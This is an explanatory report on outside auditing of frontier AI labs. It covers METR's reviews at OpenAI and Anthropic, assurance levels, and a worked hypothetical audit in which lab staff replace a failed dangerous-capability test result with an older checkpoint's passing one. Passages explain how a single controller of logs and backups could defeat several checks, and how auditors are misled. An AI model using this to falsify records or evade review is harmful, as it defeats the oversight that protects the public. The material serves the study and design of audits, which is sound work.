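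METR accepts that it was under pressure. It says it knew its report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. It also argues that OpenAI shared data generously during a busy period, and that nobody could have analyzed so much material in the time available without AI. Cotra agrees with the critics that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily.

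METR doesn't claim to have cleared OpenAI, which is the conclusion the criticism would weaken most. METR's findings about the agents are more secure, because it tested how complete its data was and published the weak points. A compliance reviewer would face the same problem with selected records, and could also test them for completeness and publish the weak points. OpenAI initially declined to collect a wider dataset, but provided one after METR showed how much was missing.

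### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Their role would include verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments", according to the passage that opens *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). OpenAI's agreement with METR did not cover compliance.

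Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how embedded evaluators could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release, and speak directly to employees. In the running example, such an evaluator might hear about the failed test on the evening it happened. But Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

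Nobody has settled how to pay for outside evaluations. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR doesn't charge for this kind of work. Accenture's independence is harder to judge, because Anthropic is investing heavily in the field in which Accenture will evaluate it. This could recreate the conflict of interest that made Gujarat's pollution auditors lenient.

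METR was the first to get the new access. In October, six of its staff moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and permission to use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but can require METR to remove sensitive information.

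The first results, published on 5 November, were in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors.

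METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than the earlier pilot, in which a lab could remove a supporting detail without readers knowing. Still, outsiders can't check how METR got from the hidden evidence to its conclusions. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different view.

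### A public figure and a private one

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was more relevant to hidden gaps. METR read both the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and a fuller private version. It agrees with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of 15 July, but thinks they may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

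The public version of the Risk Report also sounded more confident than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

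The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. METR could see this only because it had the private version. METR didn't find that Anthropic had broken a rule, and people could honestly disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. Even so, labs usually make this kind of judgment in private, and Holden Karnofsky said Anthropic's staff had felt pressure to resolve such judgments in the company's favor.

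Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't independent enough, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant generally couldn't audit someone they had lived with or dated.

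METR's view of the warning threshold is some evidence that the organization will publish conclusions a lab may not like. But Anthropic could still end the arrangement, so this doesn't answer the objection about authority. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

### Four levels of assurance

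An assurance level is a stated degree of confidence in an audit's conclusion, based on the auditor's access and methods. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale with four levels. The entries below on what levels 3 and 4 could miss follow from the scale's definition of its highest level.

| Level | Access and evidence | Time and cost | Readiness | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
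| 1 | Mostly information from the lab about a particular system | The least | The best current practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier developers | False information from the lab; risks elsewhere in the company |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the lab's statements, and a view of the whole company | Months | A near-term goal for the leading labs | Undisclosed training runs; problems in systems the auditor didn't sample |
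| 3 | Deeper checks that take less on trust | More than level 2; not yet cost-effective | Not yet feasible | Some serious, well-organized deception |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception | The most; not yet cost-effective | Not yet feasible | Deception too minor to affect the conclusion |

METR's work at OpenAI gives a rough idea of the resources an outside review needs. Three people spent six days on site and used $400,000 of computing to study one incident. Almost all of their data came from a single week. A level 2 audit would cover a whole company over several months, and the auditor would also need to understand the company's approvals, security and training.

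Brundage and colleagues published their scale before METR carried out these exercises, so placing them on it is a matter of judgment.

| Exercise | Closest level | Chance of exposing the falsified test in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 | Very low, because METR relied mainly on scores from Anthropic |
| Frontier Risk Report | 1, though it looked at whole companies | Low, because METR ran its own tests but wasn't checking release files |
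| Investigation at OpenAI | Between 1 and 2, for one incident | Very low, because release decisions were outside its scope |
| Employee-like access at Anthropic | Approaching 2 | Moderate, if METR's staff can choose which test records to open |

The scale measures how far to trust an answer, regardless of the question. The OpenAI investigation had unusually detailed evidence and a test of completeness, but it provides no assurance at any level about whether OpenAI kept its promises. The Anthropic arrangement could provide assurance about Anthropic's promises because its stated purpose includes checking commitments. To reach level 2 on that question, METR would need to choose a sample of commitments itself, trace each one to the original records, and report how many it couldn't verify.

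### Making resident evaluators compulsory

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for a law that would put evaluators inside frontier labs. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. In September he had compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison fits a legal requirement better than a voluntary scheme, because a bank can't send its supervisors away when they find something embarrassing.

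Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge is general, so a company can largely choose whom it invites and on what terms. A law could specify who appoints the evaluators, which records they can open without asking, and whether the lab can end the arrangement. It could also limit the damage from redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, who could then check evidence the company has good reason to keep from competitors.

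Resident evaluators could also become too close to the people they work beside. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend wouldn't prevent friendships in the office. Rotating the evaluators or having a second team repeat some of their checks would help, though few people are qualified to do this work.

Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Labs don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

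This is a serious problem for anyone asked to certify that a model is safe, but it matters much less for a compliance review of the running example. An evaluator inside the lab could check whether the twelfth result came from the final checkpoint, and whether the executive signed after seeing that result, without determining how dangerous the model is.

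## How should evidence from several sources be combined?

A reviewer inside a lab can check the release rule against the release file, the job scheduler's log, the staff who ran the tests, and the model itself. Any one of these can mislead. Triangulation means checking one claim against several sources that someone would have to falsify separately. It can turn several weak checks into a fairly strong one, but only if the sources could have disagreed.

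Suppose the release file, the system card and a summary for the board all list twelve passes. If staff copied the card and the summary from the file, all three would match even if the twelfth result were false, so the reviewer has seen only one source. The scheduler's log could have differed from the file, so a match between them is some evidence that the result is genuine. Under *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US audit regulator PCAOB, auditors can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type.

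Some sources only look independent. A lab can't easily change a bill in its cloud company's records, but it can edit a copy before forwarding it. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should test whether a company has modified electronic information it received from outside, or test the controls meant to prevent this. It is simpler for the reviewer to ask the cloud company for the bill directly.

### Three weak checks

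The figures in this example are invented. A reviewer has three ways to catch a concealed deviation in a release. Comparing the release file with the job log would expose it 30% of the time, interviewing staff 20%, and rerunning two of the twelve tests 15%. If each check can fail only for its own reasons, the chance that all three miss is:

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.476

The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 52%, much better than any of them alone.

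But a manager who handles the whole review could edit the job log, tell staff what to say, and load the older checkpoint for the reruns. All three checks would then fail together. If there is an even chance that someone has done this, the detection probability halves to 26%.

A fourth check with a 30% chance of success would raise the 26% to 33% if the same manager could defeat it too, but to 48% if the manager couldn't. When choosing a new source, a reviewer should therefore ask who could tamper with both it and the existing ones. At their highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues call for several audit teams with "no shared dependencies", so that nobody can fool all the teams by corrupting one thing they all rely on.

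### What a clean result is worth

Suppose, again for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 releases contain a concealed deviation, so the chance for any one release is 10% before the review. Three checks that fail independently would catch 52 of the 100 and leave 48 among the 948 releases that look clean. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a concealed deviation from 10% to about 5%. If a single act of concealment has a 50% chance of defeating all three checks, they catch 26, and a clean result lowers the chance only to 7.6%.

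| Checks | Detection probability | Chance of a concealed deviation after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Three that fail separately | 52% | 5.0% |
| Three, with an even chance that one act defeats them all | 26% | 7.6% |
| The same, plus a fourth that this act also defeats | 33% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus a fourth that this act can't defeat | 48% | 5.4% |

These calculations assume that the checks never flag a sound release. The result also depends on the starting probability. If a credible tip had already raised it to 30%, three separate clean checks would still leave it at 17%.

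Brundage and colleagues give "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment" as an example of what auditors could report at their second assurance level. At that level, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so "confirmed" is too strong for a reader who is worried about concealment. Listing the checks and how likely each one was to expose a falsified result would be more informative.

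### An audit of one release

In this version of the running example, the lab released its model on a Thursday. A month later, a reviewer arrives to check whether the lab followed the release rule. Before speaking to any managers, the reviewer breaks the rule into four claims and finds at least two sources for each claim, held by different people.

| Claim | What the testing team holds | What others hold |
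|---|---|---|
| Staff ran all twelve tests | Results in the release file | The job scheduler's log, from the infrastructure team |
| They used the final checkpoint | The checkpoint's hash in each test log | The released model's hash, from the deployment team |
| They finished before release | Dates on the results | The time of the first customer request, from the cloud company |
| The executive saw the results before approving them | The signed approval | The approval system's record of which pages the executive opened, from the IT department |

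The reviewer copies all these records on the first morning, before asking anyone to explain them, so that nobody can adjust one to fit another.

The reviewer then checks the filed results against the scheduler's log, and the log against the filed results. Eleven of the twelve filed results match a run in the log, but the twelfth, a pass dated Wednesday, does not. The log shows twelve test jobs on the final checkpoint, and one of them, from Tuesday evening, has no filed result. This suggests that someone replaced a genuine result.

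The engineer who filed the results says that Tuesday's run crashed, so he reran the test by hand on another machine on Wednesday. This is plausible. If it is true, there should be a crash report, some trace of the job on the other machine, and answers that came from the final checkpoint. The reviewer asks for all three that afternoon and finds the following:

- The scheduler recorded that Tuesday's job finished normally.
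- The other machine has no trace of a test on Wednesday.
- The infrastructure team's backups still contain Tuesday's answers. The model completed 50 of 200 dangerous tasks, and the lab's limit was 40. The filed result says 30.
- When the reviewer reruns the test on the final checkpoint, the model completes 52 tasks, close to Tuesday's result.
- The 200 filed answers are word for word the same as answers that an older checkpoint gave three weeks earlier.

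A model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so coincidence can't explain 200 identical ones. The engineer's account has failed every check that could have supported it.

The other records show no problems. The released model has the same hash as the final checkpoint, and the first customer request came after the last test. The approval system shows that the executive opened a summary of twelve passes on Wednesday and signed it ten minutes later.

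Staff did run every test on the final checkpoint before release, so the first three claims are true. The lab broke its rule at the fourth, because the executive never saw the genuine twelfth result. The reviewer's conclusion could read:

> The lab did not follow its release rule for this model. Staff ran all twelve tests on the final checkpoint, but the result the executive approved for the twelfth came from an older checkpoint. The final checkpoint's result on that test exceeded the lab's limit. The review did not establish who replaced the result or whether the executive knew. It relied partly on a job log that the lab controls, and could have missed tests run outside that log. It did not cover other releases or assess whether the twelve tests were adequate.

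The reviewer caught the false result because whoever filed it couldn't access the infrastructure team's log and backups. If one person had controlled the release file, the log and the backups, all three might have matched, and only a rerun of the twelfth test would have exposed the false result. A reviewer who reran two of the twelve tests at random would have had a one-in-six chance of picking that one.

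### When an explanation sounds good enough

Many auditors would have accepted the story about the crash. Under the PCAOB standard, asking company staff isn't enough evidence by itself, but research cited in *Eliminating biases that jeopardize audit quality* (Journal of Accountancy, 2019) suggests that as many as a third of auditors may not always check a client's explanation. Even experienced auditors tend to stop looking once an explanation seems plausible, and they give it too much weight compared with other evidence.

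*Assessing Fraud Risk, Trustworthiness, Reliability, and Truthfulness* (2010) reports the experiment closest to the reviewer's problem. In it, 64 experienced auditors assessed a fictitious company. In some versions the company had committed fraud and its managers lied about it. After reading the files and the managers' account, the auditors couldn't tell these versions from the honest ones. They then received evidence from operating staff outside finance. The auditors raised their estimates of fraud risk when this evidence contradicted the managers, as it did in the fraud versions, and lowered them when it supported the managers, as it did in the honest ones.

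It is encouraging that auditors who were poor at spotting lies still responded sensibly to a second source, but the experimenters gave them that source. *Audit evidence, technology, and judgement* (Barr-Pulliam, Calvin and colleagues, 2023), a review of 58 articles, describes another experiment in which auditors whose firms emphasized good client relationships became better at noticing attempts to persuade them, but no more likely to seek independent evidence. A reviewer should therefore decide which second source to consult before hearing the lab's explanation.

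Managers can also influence where auditors look. Luippold (2009), in *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, gave auditors accounts containing a deliberate error, along with statements from management that pointed to risks elsewhere. The auditors were unlikely to find the deliberate error when those other areas were free of errors, but they did better than in any other condition when those areas contained easy-to-find errors. A lab that volunteers its best-run tests for inspection may therefore mislead inspectors more than a lab whose records are untidy throughout.

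A manager's confidence can have a similar effect. Management-Issues' *Pulling the wool over the auditors’ eyes* describes a study in which Jennifer Joe and her colleagues had 67 senior auditors assess a fictitious company whose managers sounded either certain or hesitant. Confident statements led auditors to run fewer tests, but only when the company was high-risk, which is when they should have been most careful.

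Even when auditors have the right evidence, they can combine it badly. In one experiment reviewed by Barr-Pulliam and colleagues, 104 US auditors saw either one strongly unfavorable piece of evidence or the same piece along with several weaker unfavorable ones. The auditors were less critical when they saw the additional evidence, as if they had averaged the evidence instead of adding it up. Similarly, a missing test run at an AI lab could seem less serious when it is listed with four late signatures and a misspelled file name. The reviewer should write down what each contradiction would mean on its own before forming an overall view.

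Experience helps auditors use conflicting evidence. *Auditors' Use of Inconsistent Evidence* (Bedard and Maroney, 1997) found that managers and senior auditors were better than assistants at recognizing evidence that contradicted an explanation, and that managers were best at using it. Familiarity with the tools seems to matter too. In an experiment reported by North Carolina State University (2025), a data tool alerted auditors to a possible fraud. Among auditors who had developed the tool, 54% said the warning called for further work, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it. A reviewer who uses a program written by the lab or a predecessor to compare logs may be too quick to dismiss what it finds.

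### More sources, more false alarms

One objection to triangulation is that every new source adds false alarms, because jobs crash, clocks fall out of sync, and people forget. Suppose each of the three checks in the earlier example also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound releases. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 releases if 100 contained a concealed deviation and the checks failed independently.

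| Rule for investigating | Deviations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the best check | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| Use all three and follow up any alarm | 52 | 128 | 29% |
| Use all three and follow up only if two raise an alarm | 12 | 7 | 64% |

Using all three checks does nearly triple the false alarms, as the objection says, but waiting for two sources to raise an alarm would miss 40 of the 52 deviations that the checks can catch. It is better to treat an alarm as a reason to request another record, and to make an accusation only if the evidence supports it. A lab with 12 releases a year would have about two alarms to follow up, and a crash report might resolve one in an hour.

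The bigger problem may be how supervisors treat the people who follow up. IFAC, the international accountants' federation, describes research in which supervisors gave significantly lower ratings to staff who investigated an inconsistency for good reason but found an innocent explanation. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues found the same effect in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2019) and tried to reduce it, but failed. Rewarding reasonable investigations that find nothing can help, but experiments reported by NC State (2021) showed that it can also backfire.

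Yet Joseph Brazel, who worked on several of these studies, says auditors should expect several innocent red flags for each one that leads to fraud, according to NC State. If so, a reviewer who finds a real problem behind every red flag they pursue is probably ignoring too many others. The PCAOB standard already requires auditors to resolve inconsistencies between sources. A review team could adopt the same rule and record how it resolved each inconsistency. Following up would then be routine, and supervisors would have less reason to blame individual reviewers for it.

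### When the lab refuses a source

Suppose the lab in the worked audit had refused to hand over any answers from the twelfth test or to let the reviewer rerun it. The reviewer would still know that a run was missing from the file and a filed result was missing from the log, but couldn't prove that someone had swapped the results.

Financial auditors have rules for when a client restricts their access to evidence. Under IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, the auditor first asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board and tries to get the evidence another way. If that works, the refusal doesn't affect the opinion. If it doesn't, and undetected errors could have serious but confined effects, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for a named matter. If the errors could undermine the accounts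 as a whole, the auditor must withdraw or, if that isn't practical, issue a disclaimer, which states that the auditor can't give an opinion. Under PCAOB's stricter *AS 3105*, auditors should ordinarily issue a disclaimer whenever a client's restrictions significantly limit the audit.

These rules need some adapting for a release gate. A company's accounts can be mostly right, but a lab either completed every required step before release or it didn't. "The lab followed its release rule, except possibly for one test" sounds like a pass, even though a failure in that test would break the rule. If the review covers only this release, the reviewer should therefore issue a disclaimer. A qualified opinion could be reasonable in a review of a whole safety framework.

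| What the lab refuses | Review of this release | Review of the whole framework |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's record of the launch time, when customers can supply their own | No change | No change |
| All answers from the twelfth test, and a rerun | Disclaimer | Qualified opinion |
| The job scheduler's log for every model, with no substitute | Disclaimer | Disclaimer |

The PCAOB standard forbids auditors to write that the accounts are fair "except for the above-mentioned limitation", because the exception must be about what the missing evidence might have shown. A reviewer of the whole framework should therefore write "except for any failed result that the twelfth test's answers might have revealed", rather than "except for our limited access to test data". Under the IAASB standard, auditors who disclaim an opinion must still describe any problems they have found, so the mismatch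 between the file and the log would appear in the report.

Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a lab refuses access without a good reason, with a fair process for settling disputes. They cite the two accounting standards as precedents, but those standards are milder. An auditor who issues a disclaimer says only that the evidence is insufficient, although under the IAASB standard a refusal may also affect the auditor's view of the risk of fraud.

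Whether a refusal is suspicious depends on how often honest labs refuse. Suppose labs refuse to share the job log for 60% of releases with a concealed deviation and 20% of sound ones. If 10% of all releases have a concealed deviation, a refusal raises the chance that a particular release has one to 25%. Clean results from the interviews and reruns would then lower it only to about 18%. If labs refused equally often in both cases, a refusal would leave the chance at 10%, and the same clean results would lower it to 7%.

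### Trade secrets and security

Labs have honest reasons to refuse reviewers full access. A reviewer who can read everything could leak a release schedule, reveal a weakness in the lab's security, or help someone steal a model's weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020.

However, the worked audit needed very little secret material. The reviewer mostly used times, hashes, test names, and whether the model passed. Only the rerun and the answers to one dangerous test were sensitive, and the reviewer could have examined both at the lab without taking anything away. Labs already accept outside scrutiny of sensitive systems. Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic holds an external certificate for information security and that OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls.

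For more sensitive records, Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, in which the few people who read confidential documents stay out of decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest. Newer technology may let a reviewer test a model without seeing its weights and without the lab seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

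Dividing the records as a precaution, so that no single reviewer sees them all, would make triangulation harder. If one person reads the release file and another reads the job log, neither will notice that a result in the file has no matching run in the log. The lead reviewer should therefore see the times, test names and checkpoint hashes from every source, even if only a specialist may read the answers.

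Another common precaution, which Homewood and colleagues recommend, is to record every file the reviewer opens. This deters theft, but it would also show the lab which test the reviewer suspects, and perhaps who tipped the reviewer off. An outside security firm could keep the record and give it to the lab only after the review, or sooner if the firm saw signs of a leak. With protections like these, a lab would have fewer honest reasons to refuse access, so a refusal would be stronger evidence that it had something to hide.
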